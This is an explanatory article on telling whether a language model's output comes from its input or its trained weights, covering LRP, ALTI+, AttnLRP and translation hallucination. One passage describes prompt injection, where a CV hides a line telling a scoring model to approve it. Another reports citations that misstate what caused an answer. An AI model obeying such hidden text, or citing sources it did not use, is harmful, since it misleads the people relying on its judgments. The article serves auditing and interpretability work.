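# How to tell whether generated text comes from the input or from the model itself

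## What "from the input" and "from the model" mean

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It draws on its input and on what it learned in training. The input is whatever people or other programs give it when they use it, such as a question, a document, a sentence to translate or a set of instructions. What it learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that developers adjust while the model processes a large body of text. A single sentence of output can combine both, and the wording alone doesn't show which part came from which source.

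Researchers mostly call separating the two attribution, although they use the word loosely. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on linking generated text to evidence and found no common vocabulary. Additions from the model are easiest to spot in machine translation, where the output should carry only the content of one given sentence. They are harder to identify with general-purpose models, which people expect to add things. The troublesome case there is unprompted content, which the input neither requests nor supplies. When such content is harmful or deceptive, someone has to find out how it got there.

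### How a model generates text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) describes one step of generation. The network takes the whole sequence so far and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token. The program appends that token to the sequence and runs the network again, with no check in between.

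For translation, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, write the prediction at step *t* as

$$p(y_t \mid x_{1:S},\, y_{1:t-1})$$

Here $x_{1:S}$ is the source, the *S* tokens of the sentence to translate, and $y_{1:t-1}$ is the target prefix, the part of the translation that already exists. The weights determine *p*, the function that turns the source and prefix into probabilities.

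The method of Voita and colleagues divides each prediction between source and prefix, and the two shares always add up to 1. The weights take part in every prediction, so they cannot be a third share. At the first token there is no prefix, so the source receives the entire share, even if the token is a stock opening that the model would produce for almost any sentence. A large share for the source therefore does not establish that the content came from the source. Saying that a statement came "from the weights" means that the model would have produced it without the relevant passage, because training had already supplied the fact. Such a fact is in-weight knowledge, while information that the prompt supplies is in-context knowledge.

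The target prefix further complicates the distinction between input and model, because it is output at one step and input at the next. If a model invents a name in its first sentence, that name is part of its input when it writes the third. Voita and colleagues found that the influence of the prefix grows as a translation gets longer, so text near the end is more likely to carry over such inventions. The prefix can also come from a developer. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains how a developer can write the first words of a reply and have the model continue from them.

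### Separate and shared streams

Many translation systems use an encoder-decoder design. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this design as having three attention modules. Attention is the operation a network uses to weigh other tokens while it processes one. The first module relates source tokens to each other, the second relates output tokens to each other, and the third, cross-attention, connects the output to the source. At every step the decoder can consult the entire source, but only the output tokens generated so far (the prefix). This design is convenient for attribution because the source and the prefix reach the prediction by different routes, and a researcher can measure the information passing through each.

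Decoder-only models, now the dominant kind, put source and output in one sequence and process both with a single attention module. This design may also affect the balance between the two. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) analysed decoder-only models mathematically and concluded that the source receives less and less attention as the output grows.

In a chat system, several parties contribute to that one sequence. The developer or operator writes a system message with standing instructions, the user writes requests, and the model's earlier replies stay in the sequence. A template joins these messages into one run of tokens, with special tokens marking where each role begins. Hugging Face warns that if the token opening the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Coding assistants and other agents also add configuration files, notes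 saved from earlier sessions and tool results. "The input" is therefore a poor description of where something came from, because it covers text by people who may have no connection to each other.

Whether models keep these authors apart internally is disputed. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, and only ever predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that line. This is called prompt injection, where text that should have been data works as an instruction.

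*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal activations of 25 open-weight models when identical text appears in an assistant, a user or a system message. In 13 of the models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages when asked who had written them. The researchers edited six of these seven, and altering a few directions in each layer removed the ability in all six. So about half of the models had learned in training to sort text by origin in some form, but nothing enforces this sorting. It also follows the label that the template assigns, so text that a developer puts into the assistant's turn counts as the model's own. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know who actually wrote the text.

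### Hallucination in translation

Translation researchers use "hallucination" for output that is partly or wholly detached from the source sentence. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of hallucination and gives an example of each. For the study, professional translators annotated thousands of German–English translations.

| Kind | Meaning of the German sentence | Output |
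|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory: erroneous repetition | When the underlying rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |
| Strongly detached: fluent, with a remnant of the source | Bus and underground tickets cost too much, above all in Stockholm | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm", near the train station |
| Fully detached: fluent and unrelated | Move into the rooms, open the windows on the view, breathe deeply, marvel | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |

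These definitions exclude some errors that can be just as harmful. A translation that skips half the sentence is incomplete, but it isn't detached from the source, because what remains is still a translation. A garbled name or date isn't detached either, because it is a failed attempt to render something in the source.

For general-purpose models, "hallucination" has no such settled meaning. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) show that in language processing the word first meant unfaithfulness to a given source, and later came to cover factual errors, faulty reasoning and even expressions of uncertainty. A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a battle, for example, may not have been given a source. Findings about hallucination in translation therefore do not automatically apply to hallucination in the wider sense.

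Even the narrow sense leaves open whether the source influenced a detached translation, because an annotator judges detachment by comparing the meaning of the two texts. The sentence about friendly staff doesn't translate anything in the German, but both could come from a description of a hotel, and the source may well have made the model more likely to write about hotels.

### Two kinds of attribution

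*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the two relations corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies documents that support a piece of text because they contain the same words, a paraphrase of them, or a statement from which they follow. The same documents would support the text if another model or a person had produced it.

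Contributive attribution identifies what caused the model to produce the text. Worledge and colleagues apply this term only to training documents, and define it counterfactually, by how a model trained without a given document would behave. In their example, a model asked for the moon's diameter answers 3,475 kilometres. On one of their definitions, a document contributed to this answer if a model trained without it would say only "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would give the same length in metres.

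*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the prompt, where the counterfactual is much easier to test because one can delete a passage and run the model again. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Boer, Brink and Ulmer, 2026) uses "contributive attribution" more broadly still, for determining whether an answer depends mainly on the prompt or on the weights.

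A passage can cause a statement it does not support, as when a model misreads the passage and states something false. It can also support a statement it did not cause, as could happen in an example from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A user asks for the capital of Germany. The system retrieves a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers with that sentence and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from its training and cited the document afterwards because it matched. The answer and the correct citation are the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization.

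The researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a document, pasted the bare phrases into other documents and asked the questions again. When a phrase recurred in the new answer, the model cited the document it had been pasted into 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was on the right subject but had not been cited before. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" doesn't support an answer, so the model was evidently matching words. This is good evidence that a citation can be a poor record of what caused an answer. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from the model's weights, because a document that supported the answer could still be in the prompt.

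The word "cause" is also ambiguous. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, separate the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it carries. Suppose a programmer asks about pandas, a Python library for handling tables, and the prompt includes a page stating that the command `df.append()` works in version 1.x. The page supports the answer. But if the model also learned the fact in training, deleting the page changes nothing, so a method based on deletion gives the page a score near zero, the same as an irrelevant page would get. In controlled experiments, Trinh and colleagues found that such overlap makes the scores unreliable.

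Either reading can be right, depending on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to delete the page needs to know the effect of its text, and a score of zero correctly predicts that deletion will not help. The same score is misleading if the goal is to find out whether the model learned something from the page, because that question is about the knowledge.

### Why the origin matters to an auditor

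Suppose a deployed assistant gives a customer dangerous advice. If a line in the system prompt produced it, the operator can delete the line. If the user asked for it, the problem is that the model complies with such requests. If it came from an injected document, David C doubts that any training will fully prevent this, and recommends limiting what the surrounding system lets the model do, for example by denying privileged tools to a model that reads email from strangers. If the advice comes from the weights, editing the prompt will not remove it, and the developer may have to retrain the model.

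The categories can overlap in practice, since a prompt can bring out a tendency the model learned in training. Changing either the prompt or the training might then stop the behaviour. Factual errors raise a similar choice about what to change. Kim and colleagues rephrase a question that a model has answered wrongly. If some rewording yields the correct answer, the knowledge is present in the model and a simple change to the prompt may be enough. If no rewording works, the model probably needs outside information or further training.

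Boer and colleagues use Air Canada to illustrate why the source of generated text matters. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that did not exist. An airline in that position needs to know whether the chatbot misread the official policy or never used it. Rewording the policy page might help if the chatbot misread it, but would make no difference if the chatbot never used it.

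### Precision, recall and AUC

Many methods in this field are detectors, which score each output by how suspicious it looks. The user picks a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real cases. Reducing the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

High precision is hard to achieve when hallucinations are rare. If 20 of 10,000 translations are hallucinations, a detector that flags 90% of the hallucinations and 5% of the other translations will catch 18 hallucinations and wrongly flag 499 sound translations. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is about 3.5%. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that high recall matters most when the aim is to stop hallucinations before they reach users. Someone accusing a particular system of a particular fault would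 care more about precision.

AUC, short for area under the curve, describes a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, which some papers write as 50 and 100. AUC does not account for how rare real cases are, so the detector in the example could have an AUC above 0.9 despite its 499 false alarms. It does depend on which cases go into the test. For a detector based on attention patterns, *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.957 on fully detached translations, 0.672 on strongly detached ones and 0.568 on repetitions, which is little better than guessing.

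## Dividing a single prediction among input tokens

In an encoder-decoder translation model, a researcher can calculate how much of a single predicted token came from the source and how much from the target prefix. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Voita and colleagues adapted to translation, passes the predicted token's score back through the network and divides it at every step. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) proposed ALTI+, which estimates each token's share within every layer and multiplies these shares across layers. Both methods need the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while making a prediction), so someone who can only send requests to a commercial model cannot use either method.

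### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Before softmax turns them into probabilities, the model's scores for the tokens in its vocabulary are unrestricted numbers called logits. Voita and colleagues take the highest logit and distribute it. The network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons that hold one number each. LRP assigns every neuron a relevance *R*, its portion of the logit *f*, and requires the portions in each layer to have the same total:

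$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = f \qquad \text{for every layer } l$$

This conservation principle allows the result to be a proportion of the prediction, whereas many other methods give only an importance score on an arbitrary scale. Layer 1 is the input, and a token's contribution is the sum of the relevances of the neurons that represent it in that layer.

Many different divisions would satisfy this principle, so LRP also needs a rule for how neuron *j* passes its relevance down to the neurons *i* that feed it. In an ordinary layer, neuron *j* adds up inputs $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, each an activation multiplied by a weight, and a constant $b_j$ called the bias. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative inputs separately:

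$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ equals $z_{ij}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_j^+$ is the sum of all positive inputs, including the bias if that is positive. The terms with a superscript minus are defined the same way for negative values. Voita and colleagues set alpha to 1 and beta to 0, which leaves only the positive inputs. They made this choice by visual judgement, because they had tried giving positive and negative inputs equal weight and the resulting heat maps didn't look reasonable to them.

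Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 and no bias receives positive inputs of 3 and 1 from two source tokens and 4 from a prefix token. The inputs add up to 8, so the shares are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and the source tokens together receive 0.5. Now add a third source token with an input of −6. The neuron's sum falls from 8 to 2, but the existing shares stay the same and the new token gets zero, so a token that counts strongly against a prediction gets the same share as an irrelevant one.

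The rule doesn't directly fit softmax, layer normalisation (which rescales a vector to a standard size) or residual connections (which add a block's input to its output). For these, Voita and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line with the same slope. For a function of *n* inputs, and with zero as the reference point, they compute

$$z_{ij} = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{f(0)}{n}$$

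and put the result into the alpha-beta rule. Each input counts for its own value times the slope, plus an equal part of whatever the function would output if all inputs were zero. A residual connection only adds, so its output at zero is zero and each input simply counts for its own value. Softmax with four inputs, however, outputs 0.25 for each of them even when they are all zero. The formula then credits every input with 0.0625, whatever the tokens are.

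An encoder-decoder model isn't a single stack of layers, so the calculation takes two steps. Relevance first moves down through the decoder. Every decoder layer consults the encoder's output through cross-attention, and at each of these points some relevance leaves for the encoder. What reaches the bottom of the decoder belongs to the prefix tokens. The relevance that left then moves down through the encoder to the source tokens. The total within the decoder shrinks on the way, but all tokens together still receive the whole logit. Dividing by the logit gives

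$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

for the prediction at step *t*.

Voita and colleagues averaged these numbers over 1,000 English–French sentence pairs rather than using them to diagnose single translations. All the pairs had the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source and 23 target tokens. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally had higher source contributions. The end-of-sentence marker contributed by far the most of any source token. The researchers suggest that it may help the model track the distance to the end or the tone of the sentence. If so, part of the source's share reflects length and punctuation and has little to do with the sentence's meaning.

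### ALTI+

Using attention weights, the numbers by which the network weighs tokens, as a simpler measure can be badly misleading, because a token with a large weight may contribute almost nothing. Ferrando and colleagues found that the same end-of-sentence marker had a high attention weight in almost every layer when the prediction drew mainly on the prefix. The marker's vector was close to zero, so by attending to this source token, the network in effect skipped the source.

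ALTI+ therefore looks at the vectors that attention actually passes on. The output of an attention block at position *i* is a sum of one vector per token:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \epsilon$$

$x_j$ is the vector for token *j* as it enters the block. $T_i(x_j)$ is the same vector after the block has multiplied it by the attention weight and the block's other weights and normalised it. When $j = i$, this includes the residual connection. $\epsilon$ contains the biases. The sum is exact if the attention weights and the scale used in normalisation stay fixed at the values computed for this input.

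A token counts as influential if its transformed vector lies close to the output. ALTI+ measures closeness by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, and converts the distances into shares:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

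Suppose an output vector has norm 10 and the vectors of three tokens are at distances 4, 7 and 12 from it. Subtracting each distance from 10 gives 6, 3 and −2, and the formula replaces the −2 with 0. Dividing by the sum, 9, gives shares of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The zero vector is at distance 10 from the output, so a token receives a share only if its vector is closer than that. As with LRP, the result does not show opposing influence.

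These are shares within one layer, and the vectors entering a layer are already mixtures of several tokens. ALTI+ accounts for this by multiplying the layers' matrices of shares. Suppose a vector draws 2/3 from position A and 1/3 from position B. In the layer below, A drew 3/4 from token 1 and 1/4 from token 2, while B drew 1/4 from token 1 and 3/4 from token 2. Token 1 then contributes 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12, and token 2 contributes 5/12. In practice, the mixing is considerable. In the researchers' German–English model, only 41% of the final encoder vector at a position came from the source token at that position.

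In the decoder, the cross-attention block combines the encoder's output with a residual vector that carries the prefix. If the residual's share is 0.4, ALTI+ divides it among the prefix tokens according to their shares in the preceding self-attention block. Two prefix tokens with shares of 3/4 and 1/4 would receive 0.3 and 0.1. ALTI+ then adds up the contributions along all paths from the final decoder vector to each input token.

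ALTI+ omits the bias terms, the final softmax and the feed-forward blocks, which transform each position separately after attention. It explains the final vector, from which the model computes the logits of all tokens, so the shares are the same whether the model writes "bank" or "bench". LRP starts from the logit of a particular token and can give different shares for the two words.

The methods also treat the first output token differently. LRP always assigns it entirely to the source, even if the model invented it. ALTI+ counts the marker that starts the translation as part of the prefix, so the prefix can receive a share of even the first token.

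### A test against human word alignments

Ferrando and colleagues tested the one-layer shares on 508 German–English sentence pairs in which people had marked which words correspond. For each output word, the shares in the cross-attention block link it to one or more source words. The alignment error rate measures how far these links disagree with the human ones, with zero meaning perfect agreement. In the fifth of the model's six decoder layers, the error was 38.8 for the ALTI+ shares and 47.7 for raw attention weights, averaged over five training runs. An earlier method, which uses the length of the transformed vectors instead of their distance from the output, scored 41.4.

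*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) later reduced the error to 26.0 by measuring how much each source token adds to the logit of the word in the reference translation. This improvement supports scoring a source word by its effect on a specific output word, which ALTI+ does not do.

The test shows that the distances are better than attention weights at finding the source word that corresponds to an output word. It doesn't check the division between source and prefix, because the human annotations link only source and target words. A model could produce a word mainly from its prefix, and the links would still match the annotations if the remaining source influence came from the correct source word. The test also doesn't check the multiplication through the layers. The 2022 paper notes that producing human-like alignments and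 describing the model faithfully are different goals.

LRP and ALTI+ also differ on the end-of-sentence marker. It was the most influential source token under LRP but contributed almost nothing to the cross-attention shares in ALTI+. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different language pairs and cover different parts of the network. Still, it would be unwise to compare a source share from one method with one from the other.

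### Why the weights have no share

Each method divides quantities that the weights helped to produce, and credits the whole amount to the tokens. In LRP, a token receives the same share for an input of 3 whether that input is an activation of 3 times a weight of 1 or an activation of 0.5 times a weight of 6. One could give the weight half the credit, but the multiplication provides no reason to choose half over any other fraction.

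Biases are different, because the network adds them. In the LRP example, a positive bias of 2 raises the total from 8 to 10. The three tokens then receive 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to no token. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that Voita and colleagues restore the total by normalising afterwards. In the example, this returns the shares to 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and the bias no longer appears in the result. Reporting the bias separately wouldn't measure in-weight knowledge either, because a bias is the same constant for every input, whereas a learned fact affects the output only when it is relevant to the input.

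Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give an example in which a fact from training clearly matters. The language model Phi-1.5 continues "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", a word that isn't in the prompt. Their version of LRP identified an important neuron in layer 17 that is active on text about cold temperatures. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model wrote about the "sugary treats of the candy store" instead. But LRP continues past the neuron to the input, where it can only divide the prediction among the words of the prompt.

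The same would happen with harmful content that a model learned in training. The tokens that triggered it would receive the shares, even if they were harmless themselves. An auditor could learn from the shares what the model was responding to, but would be wrong to conclude that the prompt supplied the content.

### What a high source share leaves open

A high share for the source text doesn't show that the model used it correctly. The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial institution. If a model mistranslates a sentence about someone resting on a park bench and writes that he sat in a bank, the prediction of "bank" may still depend almost entirely on the source word.

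A high share also doesn't show that a different source would have led to a different output. Suppose the 8 in the LRP example is the winning token's final logit, and the runner-up has a logit of 3 that doesn't depend on the source. Removing the two source tokens, which account for half of the prediction, would lower the winner's logit to 4, so the model would still write the same word.

Dividing a logit can also mislead because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. A source token that did this would account for a large part of the winning logit without making the winning word more likely. A low source share can still be a useful warning, as the experiments that deliberately cause hallucinations will show.

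### Extending the methods to decoder-only models

In a decoder-only model, source and prefix no longer reach the prediction by separate routes. LRP can in principle still calculate a relevance for each token, but one of its older rules fails in attention, where the network multiplies the attention weights by vectors called values, which carry the content taken from each token. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this rule, used by Voita and colleagues, breaks conservation in that multiplication. It passes the full relevance to both the weights and the values, which doubles the total.

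Softmax caused a more visible failure. Its output is nonzero even when all its inputs are zero, and dividing that output equally among the inputs can assign relevance to an input that is exactly zero. The next step then divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues tried this equal division on the language model Llama 2, using their own rules for all other operations. The relevances ranged from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and the heat map looked like random noise. When they replaced the equal division with their own softmax rule, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

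*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) had avoided these problems by treating the attention weights as constants and passing relevance only through the values. This version credits a token for the content the model takes from it, but not for directing the model's attention elsewhere, as a question does when it makes the model look up a particular line in a document.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) restores that credit. It splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through softmax. It leaves the part due to softmax's output at zero unassigned, like a bias, so the token shares no longer add up exactly to the logit.

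The researchers tested AttnLRP on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly and checked whether the token with the highest relevance was inside the answer in the passage. For Mixtral 8x7b, a decoder-only model, it was in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for the method of Ali and colleagues. For Flan-T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model, the figures were 94% and 91%. As acknowledged in the paper, the test assumes that the model relied only on the marked answer. A model that could answer without the passage might not have used it, and the test would then count a correct explanation as an error.

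ALTI-Logit, from the 2023 paper by Ferrando and colleagues, also divides the logit, but keeps the feed-forward blocks separate. Leaving biases aside, it splits the logit of a token *w* as follows:

$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_s R_s + \sum_l M_l$$

$R_s$ is what input token *s* adds through the attention blocks, and $M_l$ is what the feed-forward block in layer *l* adds at the current position. In the paper's example, a model is about to write "time" after "Once upon a". Two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit for "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector that adds 10 and a quarter of the one that adds 4, so it contributes 5 + 1 = 6.

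The terms $M_l$ come closer to measuring the model's own share than anything in LRP or ALTI+. Achtibat and colleagues cite research that locates factual knowledge in the feed-forward blocks. But the input to a feed-forward block already contains information from the prompt, and ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the block's output back any further. A large $M_l$ could mean that the block supplied a fact, or that it transformed information from the prompt. The attention blocks also have learned weights, and ALTI-Logit includes all of their effects in the token terms. Attribution graphs, discussed below with deceptive answers, are meant to trace the computation inside the feed-forward blocks.

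### How well the newer methods agree

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on subject-verb agreement. When a model chooses between "has" and "have", its choice should depend on the subject of the sentence. They used 29,000 natural sentences and kept those on which the model chose correctly. The table gives the proportion of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. "LRP" here is the version with constant attention weights.

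| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Random scores | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

All three are far better than chance, but their ranking reverses between the two model families, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Someone applying decomposition to a new model therefore can't choose a method based on its results on another. The reference answers can also be wrong. Arras and colleagues found that the earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit had marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even where it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a measure based on the subject's rank.

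Agreement with grammar still doesn't show whether the scores predict the effect of removing a token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses simple arithmetic to show why they may not. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The result is 24 either way, and setting any one of the numbers to zero makes it zero. The shares thus depend on the order of multiplication, which doesn't affect the output.

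You and colleagues then measured the difference in BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews. They masked one token at a time and compared the change in the output with the token's relevance. On SST, a set of short texts, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the version with constant attention weights. On the longer reviews in the IMDB set, the averages were 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. These correlations are weak to moderate, and they may not carry over to chat models because the classifier doesn't generate text.

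Low correlation also doesn't prove that the relevance scores are wrong, because masking one token can have little effect when another token carries the same information. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, starting with the most relevant. On SST, removing tokens in AttnLRP's order reduced the model's score faster than removing them in the order given by masking tokens one at a time. Relevance may therefore be better at finding a group of tokens that matter together than at predicting the effect of each token alone.

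Measuring the effect of removing each token requires a separate run of the model for every token. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, plus some recomputation if memory is short. This is much less computation for a prompt of several thousand tokens, which explains the continued interest in better LRP rules. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that existing versions violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the information a model receives about word order. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that standard software records for computing gradients, which should remove the need to rewrite LRP for each architecture. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes a method for attributing predictions to a model's components.

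### From source and prefix to spans of a prompt

In a decoder-only model, the person doing the analysis has to decide which tokens belong together. One natural choice is to add up the scores within the system message, each retrieved document, the user's question and the reply so far. The last of these corresponds to the target prefix in translation. The others replace the source, and the sum for a span *g* is

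$$R_t(g) = \sum_{s \in g} R_t(s)$$

These sums are harder to read as proportions than the shares in translation, because AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit allow negative scores. Suppose a logit of 12 consists of 5 from a retrieved page, 2 from the question, −1 from the reply so far and 6 from the feed-forward blocks. The page then has no single correct share, because it contributes 42% of the whole logit and 83% of the part that ALTI-Logit assigns to tokens.

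Ferrando and colleagues avoid part of this problem by explaining the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have", so anything that raises both equally cancels out. In one of their examples, a model chooses "has", and the contrastive score correctly singles out "report", the head of the subject. An auditor could likewise compare the first word of a harmful reply with the first word of a refusal. The scores would depend on which alternative the auditor picked, so any report of them should name it.

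Some of the total may also go to tokens that nobody chose to write. In Arras and colleagues' heat maps, ALTI-Logit gave high importance to the marker that begins every text in Llama 3. Achtibat and colleagues saw the same with constant attention weights in Llama 2. Counting this marker as part of the system message would make the operator's instructions look more influential than they were.

These scores explain one token at a time. To explain an answer of several tokens, Achtibat and colleagues computed a heat map for each token and added the maps. This works for a short answer copied from a passage. In a long harmful reply, many later tokens would depend mostly on earlier tokens in the reply, and the sum would mainly reflect that dependence. Explaining the token where the reply first turned harmful would be more informative, but someone has to find that token first.

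## Experiments that make translation models hallucinate

A low source share is a useful warning only if the share falls when a model hallucinates. Checking this requires examples of hallucinations, but good translation models rarely produce them on ordinary text, so many researchers provoke them. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) lists common ways to do so, including altering the source or the target prefix, adding noise to the training data, and testing a model on a different kind of text from its training data. The results conflict, since the source share fell when researchers altered the prefix but rose slightly when they altered the source.

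### Unrelated prefixes

Voita and colleagues gave an English–French model three kinds of prefix: the beginning of a human translation, of the model's own translation, and of a French sentence that belonged to a different source. At each position they used LRP to measure how much the source contributed to the model's top prediction.

The source contributed most when the prefix came from the model's own translation. The researchers suggest this is because machine translations are simpler than human ones, with fewer rare words and less reordering. With an unrelated prefix, the source contribution dropped sharply at every position, even when the prefix was a single token. The remaining contribution was also spread more evenly across the source, so the model relied less on particular words.

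This experiment doesn't show that the model would have gone on to hallucinate, because the researchers supplied the whole prefix and looked only at the next prediction. A low source share may even be appropriate here, since any grammatical continuation of half an unrelated sentence has to depend on that half.

Ferrando and colleagues produced something closer to a real failure. They inserted the placeholder for unknown words into the prefix of their German–English model. They then compared the resulting translation with the normal one using BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. They counted the disturbed translation as a hallucination if it scored at most 3 and the normal one scored at least 20. ALTI+ showed that the model made little use of the source in these cases.

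### Exposure bias

A likely reason for this sensitivity is how translation models are trained. In standard training, the model predicts each word of a human translation given the correct preceding words. In use, the preceding words are the model's own output, which may contain errors. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Because the preceding words are always correct in training, training never penalizes the model for relying on wrong ones.

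In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They trained German–English models on medical texts and had two German speakers judge translations of other material, such as subtitles, legal texts and the Koran. The speakers judged 33% to 35% of these translations to be hallucinations, compared with 1% to 2% for medical texts. In one example, the source told the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, and the model wrote "Do not drive or use machines." The negation matches the source. The rest sounds like a medicine leaflet and probably came from the training data, although Wang and Sennrich did not trace it.

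The researchers also measured how much more probable the models rated a correct translation than an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. On the unfamiliar texts, the standard model gave the correct translation clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the tokens of both sentences similar probabilities. Once such a model has started an unrelated sentence, the later steps therefore do little to make it less likely to finish that sentence.

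To reduce exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich continued training with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations that the model generates itself. It minimises the expected loss

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Here *x* is a source sentence, *y* its human translation and $\tilde{y}$ a translation sampled from the model. $\Delta$ measures how far $\tilde{y}$ is from *y*, in this case as one minus a version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1. Since the model produces $\tilde{y}$, its own mistakes become part of the training. The proportion of hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another. Most hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can only be part of the explanation.

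The search procedure also affected how often models hallucinated. Translation systems often use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and extends the most probable ones. When Wang and Sennrich increased the number of partial translations kept from 1 to 50, hallucinations in the second model, before minimum risk training, rose from 27% to 39%. A wider search is more likely to keep an unrelated sentence past its first few tokens, where it is least probable relative to the alternatives. A decoding setting can therefore affect whether the same model hallucinates on the same source.

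Voita and colleagues directly measured reliance on the prefix, which Wang and Sennrich had not done. Given unrelated prefixes, the model with minimum risk training had the highest source contribution of those they compared. They also tried word dropout, which replaces 10% of the tokens with random ones during training. The model relied less on the side that this made unreliable, so the source contribution rose when tokens were replaced in the target prefix and fell when they were replaced in the source.

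Exposure bias also occurs outside older translation models. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) examines it in a small Qwen3 language model trained on a larger model's reasoning. The paper compares the small model's predictions when it continues its own text with its predictions when it continues the larger model's text.

### The amount and quality of training data

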